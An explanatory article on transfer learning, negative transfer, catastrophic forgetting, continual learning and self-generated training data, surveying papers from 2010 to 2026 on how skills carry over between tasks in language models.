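# Transfer learning, self-generated training data and the risks of self-directed learning loops

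## Why reuse of knowledge and self-made data were named as open problems

In machine learning, transfer is the effect, good or bad, that learning one task has on performance at another. Practice at summarising emails, for example, may help a program summarise contracts, or may leave it with habits that do not suit them. Self-generated data is training material whose problems, answers or grades come from the system being trained or an earlier version of it. Through the 2010s and into the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers listed useful transfer and learning from self-generated data among the abilities that a general intelligence would need and that existing programs mostly lacked. Together, these abilities make possible a self-directed learning loop, meaning repeated training in which the system chooses or creates what it learns from next, so that its outputs in one round shape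 later rounds.

### How a model learns

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes a hypothetical virtual assistant that takes requests in a chat window, such as finding a product or hailing a cab, and carries them out through other software. The requests it receives form a distribution, which is the range of cases together with how often each occurs. For example, cab bookings might be common and disputes over parking fines rare.

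In supervised learning, people supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as the message "get me to the airport by six" with the label "book a cab". A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. The model learns to predict a hidden part of the data, usually the next word of a text, so any text can be used for training. Pretraining is the long first stage for today's large models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, which for the assistant might be a few thousand booking conversations.

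Reinforcement learning does not need correct outputs to learn from. The model acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, such as 1 if the cab came and 0 if it did not. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward, which Jiang and colleagues write as J(θ) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t r_t]. θ stands for the weights, π for the policy and r_t for the reward at step t, while γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

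### One task at a time

Both supervised and reinforcement learning had striking successes in the 2010s, but both required a person to design the training signal. In *Unsupervised learning*, an essay for the AI company DeepMind, Graves and Clancy (2019) concluded that human trainers set the limits of what such a system can learn. They also pointed out that most of what there is to learn lies in the data and very little in the label. An image or a page of text is full of structure, whereas its label may be the single word "dog", and the outcome of a game may be a single one or zero.

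Their main example was AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012. Its lower layers had learned to respond to edges and textures, and its higher layers to objects such as wheels and dogs. Researchers found that they could reuse these features for other visual tasks, such as recognising whole scenes. The transfer was real but clearly limited, because a network trained only to name the object in the foreground does not need to keep information about the background, even if it might be useful for the next task. More detailed captions would help, but people would have to write them. Graves and Clancy proposed that systems instead learn everything they could about the data with no particular task in mind, as a toddler does for most of the day. The language model they presented as an example in 2019 was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had produced a fluent news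 story about unicorns with four horns.

The narrowness was easier to see in games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, but it could only play Go. Later programs such as AlphaZero needed far less human play to learn from, but each trained player could still play only its own game. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in the 2021 report of a long-running Stanford study of the field, distinguished the general method for producing the Go player from the player itself, which was not general.

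*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compared people with Deep Q-Networks, reinforcement-learning programs that play Atari video games, on Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The game awards points for each floe, which gives the program its intermediate goals. People can work out without those points that the aim is to build the igloo. They can also use what they have learned about the game to pursue a very different goal, for which a policy fitted to the score is of little use.

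In September 2021, the AI100 panel named three abilities as steps towards more general systems. The first was learning in a self-supervised or self-motivated way. The second was continual learning, in which a system meets a sequence of tasks, each only once, and has to use what it learned from earlier tasks without losing it. Losing an earlier ability through training on something new is called forgetting. The third was generalising between tasks, which means adapting knowledge from one task to a new situation with little or no further training.

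The panel saw progress on all three abilities. Models pretrained on text could already match the best specialised systems on difficult narrow tasks after a small amount of fine-tuning. But the panel judged the work to be "only early steps", since most of the evidence for continual and self-motivated learning came from restricted settings such as video games. It also thought AI systems were very far from human common sense. This judgement was reasonable fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, but it is a poor guide to what models can do now. The list of abilities is still relevant.

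### Who chooses the data

Self-supervised learning removed the need for labels, but people still chose what went into the dataset. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this choice had become the real bottleneck, and wrote that the field was moving from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from".

They argue that every fixed dataset is incomplete, because the facts about the world have no end, and stationary, because someone collected it on a certain date. The virtual assistant, if trained only once on a fixed set of conversations, would gradually fall behind new products, events and even turns of phrase. Reinforcement learning had a similar limit. The learner gathered its own experience by acting, but nearly always inside a simulator, which can offer only the kinds of experience its designers built into it. Continual learning addresses how to retrain a model reliably on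 new data, but leaves open where the right new data should come from.

Jiang and colleagues proposed an outer loop around ordinary training. The inner loop trains the model on the current data, and the outer loop searches for new data or tasks that the model would gain most from. The model learns nothing more from tasks it can already do and gets no usable signal from tasks far beyond its ability, so the useful tasks lie at the edge of what it can do. Parts of the idea were older. The AI100 chapter describes rewards for "intrinsic motivation", given when a program reaches somewhere new or makes a wrong prediction (and so has something to learn), as well as learned simulators that generate increasingly hard scenarios for practice.

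Jiang restated the proposal for a wider audience in *Software²*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, and acknowledged that most of the data a system could invent has no bearing on anything people want done. Designers can keep the search close to realistic tasks, but a tight constraint may rule out odd-looking exercises that would have led to useful skills. Jiang left open how tight the constraint should be.

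### The supply of human text

A more practical worry made the proposal urgent. Language models had improved largely by training on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues tried to estimate when it would run out. They estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, each equivalent to about 0.8 of an English word. Much of that text is too poor to train on, but models can usefully train on the rest several times. After adjusting for both, they estimated an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

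The largest training sets of the time had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would pass 300 trillion in just under four years. The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, gave a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. These dates move about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is strictly efficient, as many do to make the models cheaper to run.

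The obvious remedies for the shortage of human-written text were weak. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce some 70 trillion words in a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and closed social networks would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and seriously harm privacy. Villalobos and colleagues thought the most promising remedies were text that models generate themselves and transfer from fields rich in other kinds of data. Both were old open problems, but now they had to be solved before human-written text ran out.

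Elon Musk claimed that the supply of human data had already run out in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was "rapidly approaching a limit", in a passage quoted in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025).

Pretraining has not stalled, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly 13 of its models predict text they have not seen. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits research and computing power for most of the change, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. These are one company's results on one kind of text,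 its own code, so they don't show how much good human writing is left. But they are strong evidence against the idea that a shortage would have halted progress by now.

New human-written text is also getting harder to identify. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages, which found significant signs of AI authorship on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a higher estimate, over half of newly published content since January 2025. Such signs don't prove that AI wrote any particular page, and the gap between the estimates suggests how rough they are. Meanwhile, OpenAI still pays thousands of contractors, some up to $50 an hour, to assess its models' answers, and it has dismissed several for having AI do the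 work, according to People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models*.

### Where the two problems meet

If the virtual assistant transfers well but learns only from what people give it, it will need fewer examples for each new job, but somebody must still provide them. If it can invent unlimited practice requests but cannot transfer what it learns, it will improve only at the requests it invents. With both abilities, it could practise on tasks it made itself and get better at tasks nobody had prepared it for.

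Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute over how far this could go without people. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects that an efficient learning method, once found, would carry over between digital skills, and that a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm it. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the skill needed even for AI research is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run, so the data needed to learn it does not yet exist. The main question is whether practice on tasks with clear answers transfers to tasks without them.

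The need for human data limited these systems, but it also helped people oversee them. A person who labels examples or writes a reward has a chance to notice what the system is learning. If the system sets the problems, answers them and grades the answers, people lose that chance unless someone deliberately restores it. Jiang and colleagues also saw a benefit, because a system that keeps seeking new data could keep up with changes in what people value. It could do so only if it looked for evidence of those values, and The Gradient essay accordingly gives human guidance a crucial role in keeping such systems on the tasks people want.

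As of December 2026, pretraining has made broad transfer common. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the results of one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Self-made data is common where a machine can check the answer. Transformer describes how developers have models produce mathematics problems in bulk and keep the ones that pass the check. Such data is also useful more generally in the later stages of training, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a lack of human text in pretraining. Even the method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), which was designed for that shortage, starts from human documents. A model rewrites them and is rewarded for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the model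 being trained has yet to learn. Transfer is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", noting that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

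## What transfer is and why it can fail

Researchers cannot tell from one model's scores alone whether transfer occurred. If a model solves olympiad problems but miscounts the objects in a picture, its training in mathematics may not have helped it count, or may have helped slightly. To find out, researchers have to compare it with a similar model that lacked that training.

The source task is the one a learner trains on first, and the target task is the one people then want it to do. Suppose engineers want the virtual assistant to dispute parking fines, and they have 200 example disputes to train it on. They train one copy on cab bookings and then on the disputes, and a second copy on the disputes alone. Transfer is positive if the first copy makes fewer mistakes on new disputes than the second, zero if the two do equally well, and negative if the first makes more mistakes.

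Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this comparison into a formal definition. Negative transfer occurs when

R_T(A(S, T)) > R_T(A(∅, T)).

Here A is the training algorithm, S is the source data and T is the target data. ∅ means no source data, and R_T is the expected error on the target task. The difference between the two sides measures the harm, so if the error is 12% with the cab bookings and 9% without them, the harm is three percentage points. Both sides must use the same algorithm, because otherwise the difference might come from a poor choice of algorithm rather than from the source data.

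By this definition, the same source data can help a project that has little target data and harm one that has a lot. The copy trained without cab bookings can only guess if it has no disputes to learn from, so almost any earlier training will look useful by comparison. If there are a hundred thousand disputes, that copy does well on those alone, and training first on even a slightly mismatched source can make the result worse.

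### Generalisation, forgetting and continual learning

Generalisation, in the narrow sense, is success on new cases of the same task, such as a cab request that was not in the assistant's training data but comes from the same distribution. Whether something counts as generalisation or transfer depends on how people divide up tasks. Cab requests in a new city could count as new cases or as a new task.

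Forgetting is a drop in performance on the source task, as when the assistant gets worse at booking cabs while learning about fines. Continual learning has to manage both transfer and forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines the goal as fitting the current task while keeping the total expected loss on all tasks so far low, even though most of the earlier data is no longer available.

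*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures both effects from a table of scores. R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after training stage i, and stage 0 is the model before any of this training. For K tasks in sequence:

- forward transfer is the average of R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k} over tasks 2 to K
- backward transfer is the average of R_{K,k} − R_{k,k} over tasks 1 to K−1

If the assistant scored 30% on fines at the start and 42% after learning only cab bookings, forward transfer is 12 points. If its score on cab bookings then fell from 90% to 75% while it learned about fines, backward transfer is −15 points, which is forgetting.

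Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps a model before it trains on the target task, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition compares results after that training. Earlier training can therefore help at first and still lead to a worse final result. Both measures use only scores, so they can miss cases where a skill transfers without the goal it was meant to serve.

### When pretraining has already covered the task

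Suppose a large language model writes good letters about parking fines after seeing five examples. If its pretraining text contained thousands of such letters, the model is generalising to new cases of a task it has already practised, and may not be transferring anything from other kinds of writing. In principle, the definitions let us check this by removing the letters from the pretraining text, training again and comparing the results. But retraining a large model for this purpose is rarely affordable, and near-copies of a task are hard to find in trillions of words.

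In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. Before fine-tuning, the larger models already predicted Python about as well as models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English dataset. Stray Python on English web pages might have explained this, so the researchers mixed another 0.3% of Python into the pretraining data. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold.

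They concluded that most of the benefit was transfer from English. The experiment rules out stray Python as the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that transfer accounts for most of the benefit, because they never counted the Python that was already there. This distinction is very important for predicting how the model will do on a task that really is new, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants the letter written.

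### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a rule learned on one distribution will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on email from existing users and then given to a new user, whose email is different. For a rule h that makes yes-or-no decisions, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

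ε_T(h) is the target error, meaning the share of the new user's email that the filter gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is its error on the existing users' email.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two distributions differ in ways the kind of rule in use can detect. Any two rules the learner could have chosen may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other. The divergence is twice the largest such gap across all pairs of rules. If one pair disagrees on 3% of the existing users' email and 13% of the new user's, and no pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 0.10.

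The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single available rule can achieve. If the best rule misclassifies 1% of each group's email, λ is 0.02.

The proof compares the filter with this best joint rule. On the new user's email, the filter's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. By the definition of divergence, that rate is at most ½d higher than on the old email, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

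If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, so the filter will misjudge at most 17% of the new user's email. If λ is 0.40 instead, the bound rises to 0.55, which is useless because tossing a coin would give an error of 0.50.

A loose bound guarantees little, but the filter may still work well. Suppose λ is still 0.02 but half the divergence is 0.50. The bound is then 0.57, yet the filter might get only 2% of the new email wrong, because the pair of rules that disagree so much need not include this filter. A large λ is worse, because no available rule has a combined source and target error below λ. If λ is 0.40, a filter with a source error of 0.05 must have a target error of at least 0.35. Ben-David and colleagues therefore say that when λ is large, training on the source alone offers no hope of a good target rule.

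Engineers can measure the source error directly. They can also roughly estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old email from new and measuring its accuracy. But λ depends on the correct labels for the target, which they don't have, so the guarantee assumes that the two tasks are compatible.

A few target labels weaken that dependence. If training gives weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the spam example with λ at 0.02, this bound is 0.06 for equal weights and 0.012 when the target gets nine-tenths of the weight. However, relying on a small target sample makes the result depend more on chance.

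The full theorem adds a correction for estimating the divergence from a limited sample, and the correction grows with the complexity of the available rules. For a network with billions of weights, it can easily exceed 1, so the bound is more useful for explaining why transfer fails in large models than for calculating their error.

### Misleading features

A spam filter trained on a software company's email may learn that the word "invoice" is a sign of spam, even though it signals ordinary work in an accountant's email. The word appears in both distributions but predicts spam only in the source.

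Wang and colleagues showed how domain-adversarial training, a popular remedy, could make this worse. The method trains a network to find features so similar in source and target that a second network cannot tell which distribution an example came from. It assumes that every source example has a useful counterpart in the target. When a source example has no such counterpart, training still matches its features to those of an unrelated target example, which then gets the wrong label.

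Their own method weights each source example by how much it and its label resemble the target data. If D is the second network's estimate of the probability that an example came from the target, the weight is D/(1 − D), so an example with a D of 0.8 gets a weight of 4 and one with a D of 0.2 gets 0.25. They tested this on four sets of image tasks, including a move from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits and another from computer-drawn objects to video frames. The weighting improved all six existing methods they added it to, and largely prevented negative transfer even when they degraded the source data. The experiments show that unsuitable source examples cause much of the harm, but don't trace it to any one feature.

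### Conflicting answers

Sometimes the same question has different correct answers in the source and the target, which makes λ in the bound large. For example, if a cab to the airport cost £40 last year and costs £46 now, no single answer to "what is the fare?" is right for both years.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests this with four snapshots of Wikipedia taken between November 2025 and February 2026. For each pair of snapshots, it trains Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, on 500 facts that changed between them. It uses a separate set of unchanged facts to check whether the updates damage other knowledge. Methods that keep a model close to its earlier behaviour accumulated knowledge steadily but were poor at replacing outdated facts, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made the updates most effectively but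 was sensitive to errors in the reward.

The experiment shows that protection against forgetting can interfere with learning. It cannot show negative transfer in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it does not include a model that never learned the old facts. Adding a date to the question would remove the conflict between the old and new answers, because one rule could then give both correctly.

### Overwriting

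A network stores its skills in the same weights, so changing them to learn a new task can worsen its performance on an old one, even if the two tasks are compatible. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting in a small network trained on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The digit task was to tell even from odd by naming a digit, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then trained two versions of the network further on digits alone. One learned to imitate labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct digits. The other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for any correct answer. Both became accurate on digits, but the imitating version lost more of its ability to recognise clothing.

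The loss could be predicted from how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. This change was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In language models the figure was 71%, which is still high for a measure calculated only on the new task.

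In a further test, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labels would change the digit network's answers least, and trained a network to imitate them. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to protect old skills because it trains on answers the model already tends to give, rather than because it uses rewards. This favours self-generated data, which may disturb a model less than equally correct answers written by someone else.

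In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models while training them on new text. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in that text. In models of up to 12 billion weights, protecting those output weights during training prevented between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting, while correcting them afterwards recovered less than 5%.

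A model's score on an old task can fall even when the model still has the knowledge the task requires. Hou and colleagues describe work on this "spurious forgetting", in which the model stops applying that knowledge properly. The loss is recoverable, so a raw score can exaggerate how much the model has forgotten.

### Why large-scale pretraining helped

The bound suggests two reasons why pretraining made transfer easier. A source that includes recipes, court rulings, computer code and chat is less likely to be far from any given target. And a larger model can apply different rules in different contexts, so some setting of its weights is more likely to do well on both source and target. Part of the improvement also comes from turning new tasks into familiar ones, as with the parking letters.

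*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early sign that transfer would work. It tested models on text unlike their training data and found that their loss was higher than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount. The two losses improved together, so better pretraining also improved results on unfamiliar text.

Hernandez and colleagues then expressed the benefit as an amount of data. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to match the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, their results fitted

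D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with a billion weights and a million characters of Python gives

D_T = 19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁹)^0.38 ≈ 600 million characters.

Pretraining on English was thus worth about 600 times as much Python as the engineers had supplied. With ten million characters, D_T rises to about 910 million, which is only 91 times the supply, so pretraining adds proportionally less as target data grows. Pretraining on an equal mix of English and other programming languages changes k to 210,000 and α to 0.096, which raises D_T for the original million characters to about 2.1 billion.

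These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They cover one target language and models that are small by today's standards. They measure how well a model predicts text and do not directly show whether, for example, training on mathematics improves legal reasoning.

Negative transfer also appeared in the same experiments. Once more than about 100 million characters of Python were available, models with only a million weights did worse after pretraining than models trained from scratch. The gap remained even with far more Python than a model of that size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", as if the earlier training had set the weights too firmly. The result fits Wang and colleagues' argument that abundant target data makes negative transfer more likely. But better training settings might have prevented it, and it might not occur in larger models.

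### Learning after deployment

Pretraining gives a model a broad start, but its weights usually stay fixed once people are using it. Companies update their models centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Between updates, a system can save notes, retrieve documents or build up a library of reusable programs. Hou and colleagues count these as continual learning if they persist and affect later behaviour. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* defines learning more narrowly, counting only changes to the weights. Notes are easy to write and easy for people to inspect, but the system has to find the right one at the right time.

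Changing the weights without losing old skills has become more practical. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's worked example, while the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing software tools, the base model solved 42% of the tasks and the teacher solved all of them. The perfect score is less impressive because the teacher had a correct example to work from. It matters more that the teacher's answers stayed nearly twice as close to the base model's as those of a model trained to copy the examples, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. One model trained this way learned three skills in sequence and kept each, whereas a model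 trained with ordinary fine-tuning began to lose each skill when training on the next one started.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* supports the finding, within limits, in a broader comparison of eight methods on the same sequence of tasks: tool use, questions about financial reports, and biology. Only an adapted form of self-distillation finished with scores at or above the untrained model's on all three. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. However, self-distillation was among the methods that struggled with the changed Wikipedia facts. It keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which helps preserve correct answers but makes outdated ones harder to replace.

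Some companies use continual learning in narrower settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of Bosch machine data, a period in which Bosch introduced 25 product configurations. Keeping all the old sensor readings for retraining is often impractical at that scale. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. One alternative was to train a separate model for each configuration, so the gain probably reflects useful transfer between products as well as less forgetting.

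Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates a deployed language model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result for lost abilities before release. The cycle takes about five hours. When the company compared versions on users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and cover one kind of work. They also depend on a constant supply of human reactions, so this is not a closed loop.

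Researchers still disagree about how hard continual learning is. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, see the lack of it as a major obstacle to general intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a benchmark presented that year, is evidence against that prediction, at least for published methods. It uses news, software changes and users' personal histories to test whether systems can replace outdated information, combine new facts with old ones and recognise what they do not know. Methods that retrieve stored information and methods that change the weights both failed in systematic ways.

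## How far skills carry over in current models

Developers often use mathematics to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Mathematics suits this training because a program can check the answers. But most people want help with other things, and several teams have measured how this training affects a model's other abilities. It improves some and damages others, depending on the training method, the starting model and sometimes the details of the test.

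Developers mainly use imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model copies worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for a correct final answer.

### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They compared each with the model its developers had started from. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, coding and planning) and "non-reasoning" tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. They summarised the results in a Transferability Index:

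TI = 100 × ΔR_group / ΔR_math.

ΔR is the average relative gain on a group of tests, where the relative gain on one test is the change in score divided by the starting score. If mathematics improves, a positive index means the other group improved too, and a negative index means it got worse.

On non-reasoning tasks, all nine of the listed imitation models had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. However, seven of the nine imitation models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from untuned base models. A tuned model's scores on these tests have further to fall, so the starting points may explain part of the contrast.

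A controlled experiment removed that difference. Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another learned by reinforcement. The reinforcement copy's relative gains on the four non-reasoning tests were 182%, 9.3%, 1.2% and 14.0%, an average of 51.6%. Its average gain in mathematics was 175.9%, so

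TI = 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 ≈ 29.3.

The imitation copy gained almost as much in mathematics but lost about 65% on the non-reasoning tests, for an index of −41.2.

The sign of the index is more informative than its size. The 182% gain came from a test on which the base model scored only 10%, and without that test the index would fall from 29.3 to about 5. Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also mislead. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, lost less on the non-reasoning tests than the other imitation copy (45%), but its index was −250.2 because it learned much less mathematics.

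Huan and colleagues also looked at which words the training had made more or less likely. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the reinforcement copy's reply had changed rank among the possible next tokens, compared with 158 in the imitation copy's. The 158 included many uses of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which had carried over from mathematical working and were not needed in an email.

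### Training on six kinds of reasoning

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transfer among mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of seven billion and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 examples from a single domain, and then tested every model on all six domains.

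Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training data came from another domain, while logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved mainly with their own data. A model trained on all six domains together usually did as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Training on code also raised mathematics scores in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system that invents its own programming tasks.

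They suggest that the base models' pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any domain could bring that knowledge out. But they did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and the difficulty of the tests could also explain the results. Within mathematics and code, the easier tests gained more from outside training than the harder ones, and several of the tests with the lowest starting scores were in logic and simulation.

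Training on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set raised the score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Selecting harder problems can therefore improve performance in the subject a developer is tracking while reducing it in another.

### The same problems, two different models

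In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models on 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. One was Qwen3-14B-Base and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers also trained both models to imitate 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

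| Test | Qwen at start | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma at start | Gemma, reinforcement | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
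| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Correct refusals (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight after reinforcement learning and Gemma on four. After imitation, Qwen improved on four and Gemma on none. Reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation but still caused forgetting. On planning and on tool use, training on the same problems improved one model and worsened the other. Qwen also became less accurate at refusing harmful requests, although none of the mathematics problems involved refusals.

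These results partly contradict the earlier experiment. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen's instruction-following by 0.8 points, whereas Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a drop of 6.6 points. The later run was longer (200 steps against 140), and the teams set up their tests differently. On the planning test, the same untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% in the earlier study and 54.3% in the later one, but the trained versions scored 65.4% and 66.1%. Much of the planning gain in the earlier study may therefore reflect the untrained model's low score under that study's test procedure rather than a skill carried over from mathematics.

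Some of the losses also look like failures to answer in the required form. Both imitation models scored 0% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains false information, where guessing would score far higher. In one tool-use question, about axolotls, the reinforcement-trained Qwen made the same correct request to the tool as the base model, but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. The model could still pick the right tool, but a user would have received a bad response.

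To reconcile the findings, Cheng, Huang and colleagues divide an answer into two steps. The model chooses a strategy, such as algebra or a search through every case, and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more likely, and this preference spreads to tasks that the model represents in a similar way. In an idealised version of their theory, the chance of choosing a valid strategy on a new task becomes

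π_RL(M) = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

π₀ is the starting model's probability, M is the set of strategies that work on the new task, and S is the set that training favours there.

Suppose a model starts out using algebra in 50% of attempts, search in 30% and a direct answer in 20%, and training eliminates direct answers while keeping the ratio of algebra to search the same. If only search works on a new task, the chance of success rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only a direct answer works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task and hurt it on another, and the effects depend on how often the model used each method before training.

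Imitation is riskier in this theory because it favours the strategies the teacher happened to use, whereas reinforcement learning favours every strategy that earns the reward. This would explain why Gemma, which copied a Qwen teacher, lost more than the Qwen student. The theory fits the results, but it is harder to use for predicting losses because engineers cannot easily tell in advance which strategies a large model will favour on a new task.

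### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose digit experiment linked forgetting to KL divergence from the starting model, also proved why training on such answers keeps that divergence small.

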